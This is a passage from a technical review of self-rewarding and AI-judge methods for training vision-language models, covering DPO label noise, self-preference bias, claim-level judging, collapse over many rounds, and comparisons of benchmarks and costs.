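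DPO's weighting reduces the influence of easy pairs, but it also increases the influence of the judge's mistakes. If a pair's label is wrong, the other pairs teach the model the opposite preference, so the pair's margin tends to become negative and its weight rises. At a margin of −3, its weight is 0.95, twenty times that of a correctly labelled pair with a margin of 3.

The mislabelled pairs in BPO may arise partly because a model can answer correctly even from a weakened image, and BPO still labels that answer as rejected.

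It is less clear how much of the harm from hard pairs comes from wrong labels. Gao and colleagues reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of one dataset, saw no improvement, and concluded that wrong labels are not the main cause. This test is weak because if a quarter of those labels were wrong, reversing all of them would correct that quarter but make the rest wrong.

They have better evidence from UltraFeedback, where they reversed only the labels that a reward model disputed. This raised the length-adjusted win rate by less than one point for both Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, whereas dropping the hardest half of the pairs raised it by 12 points for Mistral and 7 for Llama. The reward model may have missed some wrong labels, but those it found explain little of the harm from the hardest pairs.

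Gao and colleagues think that small models cannot learn the hardest pairs. They compared three sizes of Qwen2.5, a text model from 2024, and estimated that the 3B model did best when trained on the easiest 64% of the data, and the 14B model on the easiest 81%. If vision-language models behave the same way, larger ones should be able to use pairs that helped LLaVA-1.5 7B little.

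## Can a vision-language model judge its own answers?

When the target model is also the judge, the weakness that caused an error, such as the tennis ball in the dog example, can also lead it to approve that error. Its accuracy on a general test can therefore overstate how well it judges itself. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions about objects correctly. Many of the false objects in its descriptions will come from the other 10%, where its judgment is also wrong. An outside judge with the same 90% accuracy would catch most of these errors if it makes mistakes about different objects.

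A vision-language model may write something that it would reject if asked about it directly, because it picks its words with some randomness and each word depends on the text before it. Self-judging can catch these errors, but not a misreading of the image that recurs however the question is phrased.

### Language and length

Self-judging can go wrong over many rounds, as video models show. *ISR-DPO* (Ahn, Choi and colleagues, 2025) started with a 7B model that had already learned from outside preference pairs. In each of nine rounds, the model wrote two answers to each of 17,000 prompts about videos, chose the better one, and trained on the resulting pairs with DPO.

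With plain self-rewarding, the judge often relied on what sounded plausible rather than on the video, and it favoured long answers. Training on these longer answers makes the next round's candidates longer too. In one example, the first round's answer was short and accurate, but by the ninth round it also mentioned on-screen text and included irrelevant details and assumptions.

As a remedy, Ahn and colleagues have the model describe the video and then read this description while comparing the two answers. In each round, the model revises its previous description. It does this without seeing the answers, so neither answer can introduce a false detail into the description. But the description comes from the same model as the answers, so it may repeat the same misreading of the video.

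The description raised the judge's agreement with people from 59.0% to 75.0% and kept the preferred answers shorter. The table gives simple averages of the accuracy that Ahn and colleagues report on seven sets of video questions.

| Model | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Before self-judging | 70.2 |
| Nine rounds, no description | 75.6 |
| Nine rounds, first description kept throughout | 76.2 |
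| Nine rounds, new description each round | 75.8 |
| Nine rounds, description revised each round | 77.0 |

Most of the improvement occurred even when the judge had no description and agreed with people only 59% of the time. Perhaps even weak labels help when there are enough of them, or perhaps some of the improvement had little to do with the labels.

Models that judge answers about still images have a similar fault. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) links their reliance on text to giving too much weight to how informative an answer is. A false detail can make an answer look more informative to a judge that doesn't check it against the picture.

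### Self-preference

A model may also favour an answer because it wrote it. This bias is hard to tell apart from real quality, as with GPT-4V's ratings of its own responses in VLFeedback. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) separated the two by having twelve vision-language models caption 4,500 images and then score all 54,000 captions, with and without human-written reference captions.

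They averaged the scores each judge gave to each writer. They rescaled each judge's averages to the same mean and spread, which removes differences in strictness, and then rescaled the scores each writer received, which removes differences in caption quality. The resulting scores measure how generously a judge treats a particular writer compared with the other judges.

All twelve models scored their own captions higher than the average judge did. Without any bias, each self-score would be about as likely to fall below the average as above it, so this result would be about as unlikely as flipping twelve heads in a row. InternVL2.5 8B had the strongest bias, at 3.02 standard deviations out of a possible maximum of about 3.3 with twelve judges. GPT-4o had one of the weakest, at 0.55 with reference captions and 1.08 without.

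Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model of 2025, wrote a caption that described some wood as beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who wasn't there. Most of the other judges scored the caption below their average. Gemini gave it 1 out of 1, above its average of 0.76 for its own captions.

Reference captions weakened the bias in some models, including GPT-4o, and strengthened it in others, including Gemini, whose bias rose from 1.84 to 2.64.

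The bias extends to related models. LLaVA-1.5 13B favoured two later LLaVA models, which reuse parts of its training data or network, and models built on Qwen tended to favour one another. A judge from the target model's own family may therefore remove less of the bias than an unrelated judge.

Self-preference matters less in self-rewarding than these results might suggest, because the target model writes both responses in a pair. If it favours its own work equally in both, their order doesn't change. Self-preference distorts the comparison if it is stronger for the response that the model finds more probable. Koyama and colleagues suspect that judges favour probable text, but they did not test this on pairs from a single model, and their results cover only one-sentence captions.

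Better reasoning doesn't necessarily remove the bias. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tested two text models trained to reason at length before answering, QwQ 32B and a 32B version of DeepSeek-R1. Both rated their own responses higher than trusted judgments supported, though QwQ did so only slightly.

Combining several judges can reduce bias towards a model's own answers. Koyama and colleagues fitted a weighted average of five models' scores to human ratings. The combined judge's bias towards GPT-4o's captions was 0.23, compared with 1.08 when GPT-4o judged them alone. The combined judge matched human ratings slightly better than GPT-4o on one set of captions and slightly worse on another. However, most of the five models are outside judges, so this method gives up the independence from other models that makes self-rewarding attractive.

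### Checking one claim at a time

*RLAIF-V* gives the best evidence that a vision-language model can judge itself, and the method depends on asking easier questions. Yu and colleagues score each response in three steps:

1. A language model splits the response into separate factual claims, leaving out opinions.
2. Each claim becomes a yes-or-no question. The judge looks at the image, and the method compares the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no".
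3. The score is minus the number of claims for which "no" is more probable.

For the false sentence about the sleeping dog, the questions might be "Is the dog brown?", "Is it asleep?", "Is it lying on a rug?" and "Is there a tennis ball beside it?" If the judge answers "no" only to the question about the ball, the score is −1.

Two responses from the same model usually share many claims. If the judge wrongly rejects a shared claim, both scores drop by one and the ranking stays the same. The two sentences about the dog differ only in the armchair and the ball, so only the judge's answers about those two details affect the ranking. A single score for the whole response can also depend on its style, its length and how the judge weighs several criteria.

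Yu and colleagues compared this method with giving the judge a long prompt that listed several criteria and having it return one overall score. They trained LLaVA-1.5 7B, a 2023 model, on preference pairs from each method. Before this training, the model hallucinated an object in 54.5% of its responses on Object HalBench and answered 73.5% of AMBER's yes/no questions correctly.

| Judge | Method | Agreement with people (%) | Object HalBench, responses with a hallucinated object (%) | AMBER, accuracy on yes/no questions (%) |
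|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | Claim by claim | 96.7 | 20.6 | 80.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | One overall score | 66.7 | 53.1 | 73.5 |
| OmniLMM 12B | Claim by claim | 90.0 | 33.0 | 75.2 |

When the 34B model gave each response a single overall score, its labels were almost useless for training. Agreement here means that people found the preferred response at least as good as the rejected one. Because ties count, random labels would score above 50%, so 66.7% is weaker evidence of label quality than it appears.

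The 12B judge's labels were nearly as accurate as GPT-4V's in VLFeedback (92.3%), but clearly worse for training than the 34B judge's. Their agreement was less than seven points lower than that of the 34B judge's labels, but the hallucination rate after training was more than twelve points higher.

LLaVA-1.5 wrote the responses in all of these runs, so none of them involved self-judging. In another experiment, OmniLMM 12B, an open model from 2024, judged its own responses claim by claim over four rounds. The share of its responses with a hallucinated object fell from 19.4% to 4.5%. In human checks of its responses to 146 prompts, the share with any hallucination fell from 52.7% to 35.6%. Its accuracy on AMBER's questions rose from 86.5% to 88.0%, and its score on a test of general ability rose slightly.

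OmniLMM could therefore find many of its own errors when asked about them one by one. But it was already fairly accurate, and the result may not hold for weaker models. The main results also don't include a run where a stronger model judged OmniLMM's responses, so they can't show how much accuracy was lost by self-judging.

Counting rejected claims does not penalize a response for what it leaves out. "A dog" contains almost nothing to reject, so it could rank above a long, useful description with one small error. Yu and colleagues therefore balance the lengths of preferred and rejected responses.

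Yu and colleagues also had the model judge its own answers after training. It wrote several answers to a question and kept the one with the highest implicit reward per token. With sixteen answers to choose from, the trained OmniLMM's hallucination rate in the human check fell further, from 35.6% to 29.5%.

The division by length was necessary. Selecting among LLaVA-1.5 7B's answers by OmniLMM's implicit reward yielded answers 7.7 words shorter than average without the division and 3.9 words longer with it. A self-judge can thus favour short or long answers, depending on how it calculates the score.

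### When self-rewarding collapses

Self-rewarding becomes riskier when each round changes the judge. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, studied this in text-only models from 3B to 8B parameters. They measured self-reward fidelity, which is how closely a model's scores for its own answers match a trusted judge's:

$$\text{SRF}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,1 - |o(x,y) - r_\theta(x,y)|\,\big]$$

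Here $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is the current model's answer to it. The trusted judge, GPT-5, gives the answer a score $o$, and the model gives it a score $r_\theta$, both between 0 and 1. If both can only approve or reject, fidelity is the percentage of answers on which they agree. Fidelity uses the model's own current answers, so it avoids the problem that a model may judge well on a general test but judge its own answers badly.

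Zhu and colleagues tested how much fidelity the training needs. They lowered the fidelity by flipping some of the correct labels that Llama 3.1 8B gave its own answers to safety prompts. At the start, 89.9% of the model's answers were good by GPT-5's standard, and its fidelity was 84.8%. The table shows the change after three rounds. The 76.3% is calculated from the share of labels they flipped.

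| Fidelity at the start (%) | Change in good answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 84.8 (labels unchanged) | +2.3 |
| 80.6 | +0.3 |
| 76.3 | −6.1 |
| 72.1 | −13.3 |
| 17.0 | −78.3 |

Correcting wrong labels raised the share of good answers to up to 95.6%. Self-rewarding thus clearly helped when the starting fidelity was about 85% or higher, and did harm when it was below about 80%.

These figures are not a general threshold, since Qwen3 4B improved on a set of reasoning questions despite a starting fidelity of only 78.5%. Zhu and colleagues did not test images, and misreading an image could make a model's mistakes more consistent.

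Much of the harm came from updating the judge. A control experiment kept the original model as the judge and updated only the model writing the answers. Both versions started at 72.1% fidelity and had the same first round. Over the next two rounds, the self-rewarding model lost another 12.8 points, while the version with the frozen judge lost 0.1. Wrong labels therefore accounted for about half a point of the self-rewarding model's 13.3-point loss, in the first round, and feedback between judging and writing answers accounted for nearly all the rest.

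At a fidelity of 17.0%, the model lost a further 48.8 points without a frozen judge and 6.0 points with one. Freezing the judge again prevented most of the later losses, but the model had already lost nearly 30 points in the first round.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the feedback to shared parameters, because a training step meant to improve the answers also changes how the model judges. The step can improve both abilities if the labels are mostly right, but if enough of them are wrong, it can make the model a worse judge, which produces more wrong labels in the next round. They prove that a single step can have either effect, depending on whether the two gradients point in similar or opposing directions, but they don't prove that a full collapse must follow.

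Collapse can happen without tampering with the labels. Three rounds of ordinary self-rewarding on the safety prompts reduced Llama 3.2 3B's share of good answers from 88.6% to 45.4% and its fidelity from 71.8% to 44.4%. A judge that approves everything has a fidelity equal to the share of good answers. The two figures ended only one percentage point apart, so the model was probably approving nearly all its answers by then. Zhu and colleagues also found that changing only the training prompts could cause collapse.

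High fidelity isn't enough either. At the start, Llama 3.1 8B had a fidelity of 84.8%, but it would have reached 89.9% by approving every answer. A judge that approves every answer is useless for building preference pairs, because it never prefers one response to another. Developers therefore also need to check how often the judge ranks a good answer above a bad one.

Checking fidelity takes fairly few trusted labels. True fidelity was 91.1% for a healthy version of Llama 3.1 8B and 74.4% for a damaged one. Estimates from 32 trusted labels averaged 90.5% and 73.3%, with standard deviations of 3.0 and 4.3 points. With 256 labels, the standard deviations fell below two points. A developer can therefore have people check a small sample after every round and stop if fidelity drops.

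### Holding the judge steady

Freezing the judge lowers performance only slightly when self-rewarding is going well. In ordinary training, Llama 3.1 8B ended with 91.5% good answers when the judge was frozen and 92.2% when it wasn't. A frozen judge can't improve, but most of CSR's gain on images came in its first round, when the judge was still the original model. Freezing doesn't correct the judge's existing mistakes, so the model may still learn a misreading the judge had from the start.

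Zhu and colleagues propose a less strict version. They calculate which parameter changes would alter the model's verdicts on 16 fixed answers, then halve the part of each training update that would make those changes. This left Llama 3.1 8B with 91.9% good answers, and the 3B model with 84.4% instead of 45.4%. The 3B model still ended below its starting point of 88.6%, so it would have done better without self-rewarding.

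Another remedy is to trust the judge less when its rankings change between rounds. In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) had a text model write five answers to each prompt. The current model and the previous round's model each ranked the answers by how much training had raised their probability. If two good answers differ only slightly, the models may well rank them differently.

Let $C$ be the share of pairs that both models put in the same order, averaged over all prompts. CREAM takes the answers that the current model ranks highest and lowest and trains on this loss:

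$$\mathcal{L} = C\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_w, y_l) + (1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_l, y_w)$$

The second term swaps the preferred and rejected responses. For a single pair, the total loss is lowest when $\sigma(M) = C$, where $M$ is the implicit reward margin. If the models agree on 70% of pairs, training moves the margin toward $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85, and reduces it if it is larger. In ordinary DPO, a wider margin always lowers the loss.

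Wang and colleagues tested CREAM on Llama 2 and Llama 3 models of about 7 billion parameters. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of reasoning and knowledge questions. The outside judge was a reward model that also had access to the correct answers.

| Training | Llama 2 (%) | Llama 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before self-rewarding | 49.4 | 80.2 |
| Plain self-rewarding, two rounds | 40.1 | 80.7 |
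| CREAM, two rounds | 50.5 | 83.4 |
| Outside judge, two rounds | 59.4 | 82.1 |

CREAM prevented the weaker model's decline but improved it only about a tenth as much as the outside judge did. Llama 3 did slightly better with CREAM than with the outside judge, so consistency seems to help most when the model is already a reasonable judge. Even with CREAM, the models ranked no more than about 70% of pairs correctly.

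The method has two limits. Because $C$ is an average over all prompts, it softens every label equally, whether or not the label is doubtful. Also, two rounds can agree and both be wrong. For example, a vision-language model that always hallucinates a tennis ball beside the dog would be perfectly consistent between rounds.

Zhu and colleagues later tried CREAM on the 3B model that had collapsed. The model ended with 56.4% good answers instead of 45.4%, still far below the 88.6% it had before training.

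### Letting CLIP order the pairs

A developer can also use something other than the target model to make the final choice between responses. *Efficient Self-Improvement in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes its method as judge-free because no large model compares the responses. The method still uses CLIP to rank them, so in practice CLIP is an outside judge, as it partly is in CSR.

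The target model describes each image twice, with a different amount of deliberate hallucination each time. For every token, the method mixes the model's probabilities with and without the image:

$$t = (1-h)\,t_{\text{image}} + h\,t_{\text{no image}}$$

The ratio $h$ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the model gives "armchair" a probability of 0.6 and "ball" 0.3 with the image, but 0.1 and 0.5 without it. With $h = 0.5$, the mixed probabilities are 0.35 for "armchair" and 0.40 for "ball", so the false word becomes more likely.

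The description written with the lower $h$ starts as the preferred response. CLIP then scores each sentence against the image, and if the other description has the higher average, the two swap places. This guards against pairs in which the supposedly better description contains more errors. Swapping such pairs worked better than discarding them.

Deng and colleagues generated 100,000 pairs with LLaVA-1.5 13B, a 2023 model, and sorted them into ten groups by the difference in CLIP score. After one round of DPO, the share of responses with a hallucinated object on Object HalBench fell from 51.6% to 9.4%. On a separate set of 150 difficult images, GPT-4o's ratings rose from 6.6 to 7.7 out of 10 for accuracy and from 6.6 to 7.8 for completeness, so the model didn't improve merely by describing less.

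Pairs with a moderate difference in CLIP score worked best. But Deng and colleagues trained a separate model on each group and compared the models on the same tests, so the best result may be partly due to chance. They also tried only one round, so their results don't show whether CLIP would prevent a decline over many rounds. Their CLIP scorer uses the same encoder as LLaVA-1.5, so both have that encoder's weaknesses.

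### Judges trained without human labels

A developer can first teach a model to judge instead of relying on the target model's existing judgment. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) describes a method in which a model creates pairs of responses with a known difference in quality, writes judgments of them, and learns only from the judgments that match the known order. The method raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 11B on VL-RewardBench from 38% to 51%, which is still about as good as guessing between two responses.

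Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, obtained much better results by training only a small set of weights and leaving Qwen3-VL, an open model from 2025, unchanged. The reward is a weighted sum of the internal states that Qwen3-VL produces while processing a response, averaged over the response. For the 2B model, this sum has 2,048 weights.

Each training pair consists of a caption from the web and an altered copy. In one example, the original mentions two horses next to a red fence, and in the copy the fence is blue. Most alterations change a detail like this, replace the end of the caption or rearrange its clauses. The method needs no human preference labels for these pairs, though the researchers used a labelled benchmark to choose which layer of the network to read.

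When the 8B model's own probabilities were used to rank the responses, it chose correctly on 54.2% of VL-RewardBench. With the learned weights, the same frozen model reached 68.2% and the 32B version reached 72.4%, both above GPT-4o's 65.8%. The improvement was largest on hallucination, where the 8B model rose from 55.4% to 76.5%. A vision-language model can therefore contain information about which statement is accurate and still assign a higher probability to an inaccurate one, which is a strong argument against using raw probability as a self-reward.

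A high benchmark score did not make a judge more useful. Li and colleagues had Qwen3-VL write sixteen answers to each prompt and had different judges pick one. On image descriptions, the judges trained on altered captions did no better than taking the model's most probable answer.

The researchers then trained another judge on 3,462 pairs of the model's own answers, using automatic checks to mark which answer in each pair was correct. This judge scored only 61.5% on VL-RewardBench, the lowest of the three they compared, but it picked the best descriptions, with a $\text{CHAIR}_S$ 5.1 percentage points lower than that of the most probable answers. Part of that advantage comes from using CHAIR itself as the automatic check for descriptions. This judge also learned from errors that Qwen3-VL actually makes, rather than from the artificial alterations used to train the other two.

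How useful a judge is also depends on the answers it chooses from. On two standard sets of questions, choosing the most common of the sixteen answers worked better than using the trained judges. On harder questions, where the 8B model's most common answer was often wrong, the judges did 7 to 11 points better than this method. But on these questions, ranking the answers by the model's own probabilities worked about as well as the trained judges, even though this ranking had a poor benchmark score.

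An earlier study cited by Li and colleagues found a correlation above 0.9 between judges' accuracy on VL-RewardBench and their success in choosing answers. That study covered judges that write out their verdicts and used a single set of questions. It is safer to test a judge on the target model's own responses, as self-reward fidelity does.

Better selection doesn't guarantee better training. Li and colleagues trained the model for one round with DPO on pairs of its own descriptions. The share of descriptions with a hallucinated object fell from 44.6% to 39.0% when a judge trained on altered captions chose the preferred ones, to 41.4% with automatically checked labels, and to 41.2% with random pairs. Most of the improvement thus required no accurate judgment, which might help explain why the video model improved so much with a judge that agreed with people only 59% of the time. A fall in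 hallucination after self-rewarding is therefore weak evidence that the model judged its answers well, unless the study also tests random pairs.

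## Direct comparisons of results and costs

Random labels reduced hallucination in Qwen3-VL about as much as automatically checked labels, so a good score after training is weak evidence that the judge is accurate. A fair comparison of feedback sources must use the same prompts, responses and amount of training for each source. Most published comparisons, including the one in the Calibrated Self-Rewarding (CSR) paper, change several of these at once.

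### The CSR benchmark table

Zhou and colleagues compared versions of LLaVA-1.5 7B, a 2023 model, on ten benchmarks that give twelve scores. To average them, they divide the two MME scores by 16 and 4 and subtract the two CHAIR scores from 100. For the untrained model, the eight scores that need no conversion add up to 481.5, so the average is

$$\frac{\frac{1510.7}{16} + \frac{348.2}{4} + 481.5 + (100 - 48.8) + (100 - 14.9)}{12} = 66.6$$

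The table shows the same calculation for the other versions, with and without the two CHAIR scores. "Plain self-rewarding" means LLaVA-1.5 chose between two of its own responses without using CLIP.

| Preference data | All 12 scores | Without CHAIR | $\text{CHAIR}_S$ (%) | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.6 | 66.3 | 48.8 | 63.4 |
| VLFeedback (GPT-4V's ratings) | 66.6 | 65.2 | 40.3 | 62.1 |
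| LLaVA-RLHF (human choices) | 67.0 | 65.4 | 38.7 | 63.7 |
| POVID (GPT-4V's planted errors) | 68.8 | 66.9 | 35.2 | 68.7 |
| RLHF-V (human corrections) | 69.4 | 67.0 | 29.7 | 65.4 |
| Plain self-rewarding | 70.3 | 67.4 | 24.0 | 61.2 |
| CSR, one round | 71.0 | 68.6 | 26.6 | 69.7 |
| CSR, three rounds | 72.1 | 69.2 | 21.0 | 71.1 |

CSR ranks first on both averages, but excluding CHAIR reduces its gain over the untrained model from 5.5 points to 2.9 and its lead over RLHF-V from 2.7 to 2.2. It also reduces plain self-rewarding's lead over RLHF-V from 0.9 to 0.4. The CSR paper's abstract gives 7.62% as CSR's improvement over existing methods, but the main text gives the same figure for its improvement over the untrained model.

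The scaling also gives some benchmarks more weight. MME scores each task out of 200, so dividing the total for the four cognition tasks by 4 gives a maximum of 200 rather than 100, and the perception score can reach 125. If both scores had a maximum of 100 and CHAIR were excluded, plain self-rewarding would lead RLHF-V by only 0.2 points, and CSR would lead RLHF-V by 1.9.

Plain self-rewarding reduced object hallucination but made the model slightly less helpful, lowering its LLaVA-Bench score from 63.4 to 61.2. CSR raised that score to 71.1. With CHAIR excluded, this 60-question benchmark accounts for more than half of CSR's lead over plain self-rewarding. The 13B model's score without CHAIR stayed at 67.9 with plain self-rewarding and rose to 69.9 with CSR.

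The table can't isolate the effect of the judge. The outside datasets have their own prompts, range from a few thousand examples to more than 80,000, and often contain responses that other models wrote. Training on these datasets also lasted one round, while CSR's training lasted three. The extra rounds don't explain all of CSR's lead, because CSR was already 1.6 points ahead of RLHF-V after the first round. But in that round CSR differed from RLHF-V in its prompts, the writer of the preferred responses, the form of the feedback and the judge.

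The fairest comparison in the table is between CSR and plain self-rewarding, which used the same images and prompts. However, CSR built its responses through a sentence-by-sentence search, whereas plain self-rewarding sampled two whole responses. The search may have produced better preference pairs regardless of how CLIP scored them.

### How much results depend on the tester

Most of the figures for outside data in CSR's table come from the POVID paper, not from new runs. This matters because results for the same method vary between groups. Four papers give the percentage of LLaVA-1.5 7B's descriptions that contain a hallucinated object, both before and after training with POVID.

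| Paper | Before (%) | After (%) | Reduction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| POVID | 66.8 | 31.8 | 35.0 |
| CSR | 48.8 | 35.2 | 13.6 |
| SIMA | 50.8 | 48.4 | 2.4 |
| RLAIF-V | 54.5 | 48.1 | 6.4 |

The first three papers share two authors, but their tests used different images and questions, and RLAIF-V used Object HalBench instead of the original CHAIR test. CSR's test used 500 images, while SIMA's used 5,000 images paired at random with five questions. Amirloo and colleagues found both CHAIR and Object HalBench very noisy, with improvements that depended on which kinds of hallucination each could detect. A lead of a few points on CHAIR is therefore weak evidence that one source of feedback is better than another.

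POVID's effect on MMHal-Bench was much more consistent. It raised the score by 0.27 in the POVID paper, 0.24 in SIMA's and 0.22 in RLAIF-V's, although the starting scores ranged from 1.86 to 2.42. At least on this test, changes from a shared starting model are easier to compare across papers than final scores.

Wang and colleagues, who proposed SIMA, also compared several sources of preference data on LLaVA-1.5 7B. Self-judged pairs lowered $\text{CHAIR}_S$ to 40.9%, compared with 45.3% for LLaVA-RLHF's human preferences and 48.4% for POVID. CSR's table also puts self-judging ahead, but it ranks POVID above the human preferences. SIMA's judge saw reference answers, so the result doesn't show that an unaided model judges better than people.

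Only Yu and colleagues, in their work on RLAIF-V, had people check the responses of models trained by several methods. Before training, 67.1% of LLaVA-1.5 7B's answers to 146 prompts contained a hallucination. The rate was 67.8% after POVID, 53.4% after HA-DPO, which uses GPT-4 to correct errors in descriptions, and 44.5% after RLAIF-V with an open 34B model as the judge. Training on POVID's planted errors showed no benefit in this check, although it had reduced object hallucination in every automatic test.

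### Equal amounts of data

Amirloo and colleagues removed dataset size as a confounder by drawing 5,000 examples from each of three datasets. They trained LLaVA-1.6 7B, a model from early 2024, on each sample with DPO. The MMHal-Bench scores again come from their own version of the test.

| Preference data | POPE | MMHal-Bench | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet | Objects mentioned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
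| None | 86.4 | 2.75 | 80.9 | 43.9 | 68.1 |
| VLFeedback | 86.3 | 3.00 | 83.1 | 43.2 | 68.0 |
| POVID | 88.2 | 2.93 | 81.9 | 43.4 | 71.8 |
| RLHF-V | 84.4 | 3.35 | 72.1 | 39.7 | 64.7 |

The human corrections gave the best MMHal-Bench score and the worst score on every other benchmark. In CSR's table, the same kind of data slightly raised LLaVA-1.5's LLaVA-Bench score, but here it lowered the stronger LLaVA-1.6's score by almost nine points. A dataset that helps an older model can make a newer one worse if the newer model already writes better answers than the data contains.

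When the number of VLFeedback examples increased from 5,000 to the full 80,000, the LLaVA-Bench score rose to more than 90, but POPE fell to 81.8. In CSR's table, POPE also fell for LLaVA-1.5, from 85.9 to 83.7, so this side effect of VLFeedback appears in two base models.

Li and colleagues, who made VLFeedback, ran a smaller test on Qwen-VL-Chat, a 2023 model. They compared RLHF-V's 1,400 human-corrected examples with 1,400 prompts from VLFeedback, pairing the responses that GPT-4V rated highest and lowest for each prompt. Training on the human corrections reduced hallucination on MMHal-Bench but lowered scores for cognition and general ability. Training on the GPT-4V-rated pairs improved perception and general ability and left the MMHal-Bench score about the same.

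The two studies agree, but their datasets differ in the form of the feedback as well as the judge, so the results don't show that people are better at spotting hallucinations and GPT-4V at recognising helpful answers. If GPT-4V had corrected descriptions and people had ranked varied answers, the results might have been reversed. Amirloo and colleagues also tried many training settings for each dataset and reported the best results, which makes small differences between the rows less reliable.

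### Changing only the judge

Two experiments on vision-language models come close to isolating the effect of the judge. In one, Amirloo and colleagues compared LLaVA-1.6 7B and 34B as judges of pairs of responses newly generated by the 7B model. Only the judge differed at first, but each judge's choices then changed the responses the 7B model generated next.

Besides its advantage on MMHal-Bench and MM-Vet, the larger judge gave slightly better results on LLaVA-Bench (82.6 against 81.6) and in objects mentioned (68.5% against 67.4%). POPE was 86.5 with either judge. On existing datasets, the 7B judge chose the right response in 79% of VLFeedback pairs, 82% of RLHF-V pairs and 93% of POVID pairs. Despite this accuracy, the model gained little from training on its own judgments. Two of its own responses probably differ less than the paired responses in those datasets.

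Wang and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5 7B judge the same pairs of responses with and without criteria about objects, relationships and attributes in its instructions. The two sets of labels differed on about a fifth of the pairs. The agreement figures below come from 500 pairs that the researchers also judged themselves. Mementos tests descriptions of image sequences, and its score here is for naming the right objects.

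| Labels | Agreement with people (%) | $\text{CHAIR}_S$ (%) | MMHal-Bench | LLaVA-Bench | Mementos, objects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 50.8 | 2.04 | 63.4 | 39.3 |
| Without criteria | 78.2 | 41.5 | 2.12 | 63.3 | 41.6 |
| With criteria | 89.8 | 40.9 | 2.30 | 66.1 | 46.1 |

The less accurate labels achieved 94% of the reduction in $\text{CHAIR}_S$ that the more accurate labels did, but only about a third of the gain on MMHal-Bench and Mementos, and none of the gain on LLaVA-Bench. Better judging evidently matters more for answering varied questions than for keeping nonexistent objects out of descriptions. This fits the result for random labels in Qwen3-VL. It also weakens CSR's table as evidence for self-reward, because the ranking in that table depends heavily on CHAIR.

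GPT-4V, a much stronger outside judge, agreed with the researchers on 95.6% of the 500 pairs when given the same criteria and reference answers, about six points above the self-judge. Five hundred pairs are too few to show how much that difference would matter in training.

Accuracy on a benchmark can't replace such a training test. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a study of text models, found that the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 scored higher than its prompted judge on RewardBench 2, a standard test of judges. But models trained on data labelled by the reward model were significantly worse than those trained on data labelled by the prompted judge.

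More recent work on images has tested only parts of the question. ViPSy's three outside judges agreed so closely that a training comparison between them could show little. Neither ViPSy nor the Qwen3-VL experiment collected labels for the same pairs from people, an outside model and the target model, then trained a separate copy of the target model on each set. Such an experiment would be simple to run, and a later part of this comparison suggests it would be cheap apart from the human labels.

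### What each source costs

The cost of human judgments depends on how much work each one takes. LLaVA-RLHF's 10,000 human comparisons cost about $3,000, or 30 cents each, although Li and colleagues list them at 50 cents. To compare two trained versions of a model, *LPOI* (2025) paid crowdworkers up to 50 cents per task and showed each pair to three of them, for a maximum of $1.50 per pair. Agreement between the workers ranged from 0.63 to 0.82, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is a good reason to collect more than one vote.

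Detailed annotation takes far more labour. MM-RLHF used more than 50 annotators for two months to produce 120,000 pairs. If each worked 170 hours a month, that is about 17,000 hours, or 8.5 minutes per pair, excluding time spent by the specialists who checked the work. At an assumed $15 an hour, each pair would cost about $2.10.

Machine judgment costs much less than human annotation. Li and colleagues paid $0.0003 for each aspect of each response that GPT-4V rated. With three aspects and four responses, this comes to about $0.004 per prompt, or roughly $330 for the whole dataset. They put the cost at about 1/45 of that of human annotation, but their own figures of $0.004 and $0.50 give 1/125. The charge also seems low for a request with an image, four responses and twelve written reasons, so it would be prudent to budget for more.

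Developers who run judges on their own hardware pay no fee per label but still need computing time. With a 34B outside judge, RLAIF-V took 48 hours to collect data for the 7B model and 6 hours to train it on eight A100 graphics processors (GPUs). This amounted to 384 GPU-hours for data and 48 for training, over four rounds of 4,000 prompts. When OmniLMM 12B judged itself, data collection took 400 GPU-hours and training took 64. Self-judging did not reduce computing time, partly because the target model was larger and partly because checking each claim separately takes many steps whichever model is the judge.

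Zhou and colleagues report that fine-tuning with CSR on one A100 took about 3.5 hours for the 7B model and 5 hours for the 13B model. They don't state whether this includes generating and scoring the responses. It very probably doesn't, because three rounds of 13,000 prompts in 3.5 hours would leave a third of a second per prompt for the sentence-by-sentence search, scoring and training combined.

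SIMA's training times also indicate that the times Zhou and colleagues report for CSR most likely cover the training in a single round. Wang and colleagues needed 15 GPU-hours to train LLaVA-1.5 7B for three passes over 17,000 pairs, or 1.06 seconds per pair for each pass. At that rate, one pass over CSR's 13,000 pairs would take 3.8 hours. The 13B model took 7 hours for one pass, which gives 5.4 hours for CSR's pairs. Both estimates are close to the times reported for CSR. If those times do cover one round, three rounds would take about 10 hours for the 7B model, plus the unreported time for generating responses.

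Training time per pair is similar for other models, so the source of the labels makes little difference to it. Silkie took at most 320 GPU-hours for three passes over nearly 400,000 pairs, or just under one GPU-second per pair per pass. RLAIF-V's 7B model took at least 1.35 GPU-seconds.

| Judge | Labour | API charges | Computing time | Limits on use | Cost for a new target model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
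| People choosing between responses | $0.30 to $1.50 per pair | None | Writing responses, training | Annotators must be allowed to see the images | Full price for judging new responses |
| People ranking and explaining | About 8.5 minutes per pair | None for judging | Writing responses, training | Same as above | Full price for judging new responses |
| Commercial model | Spot checks | $0.004 per prompt for VLFeedback | Writing responses, training | Provider's terms may restrict training on its output | Same charge again, at the current price |
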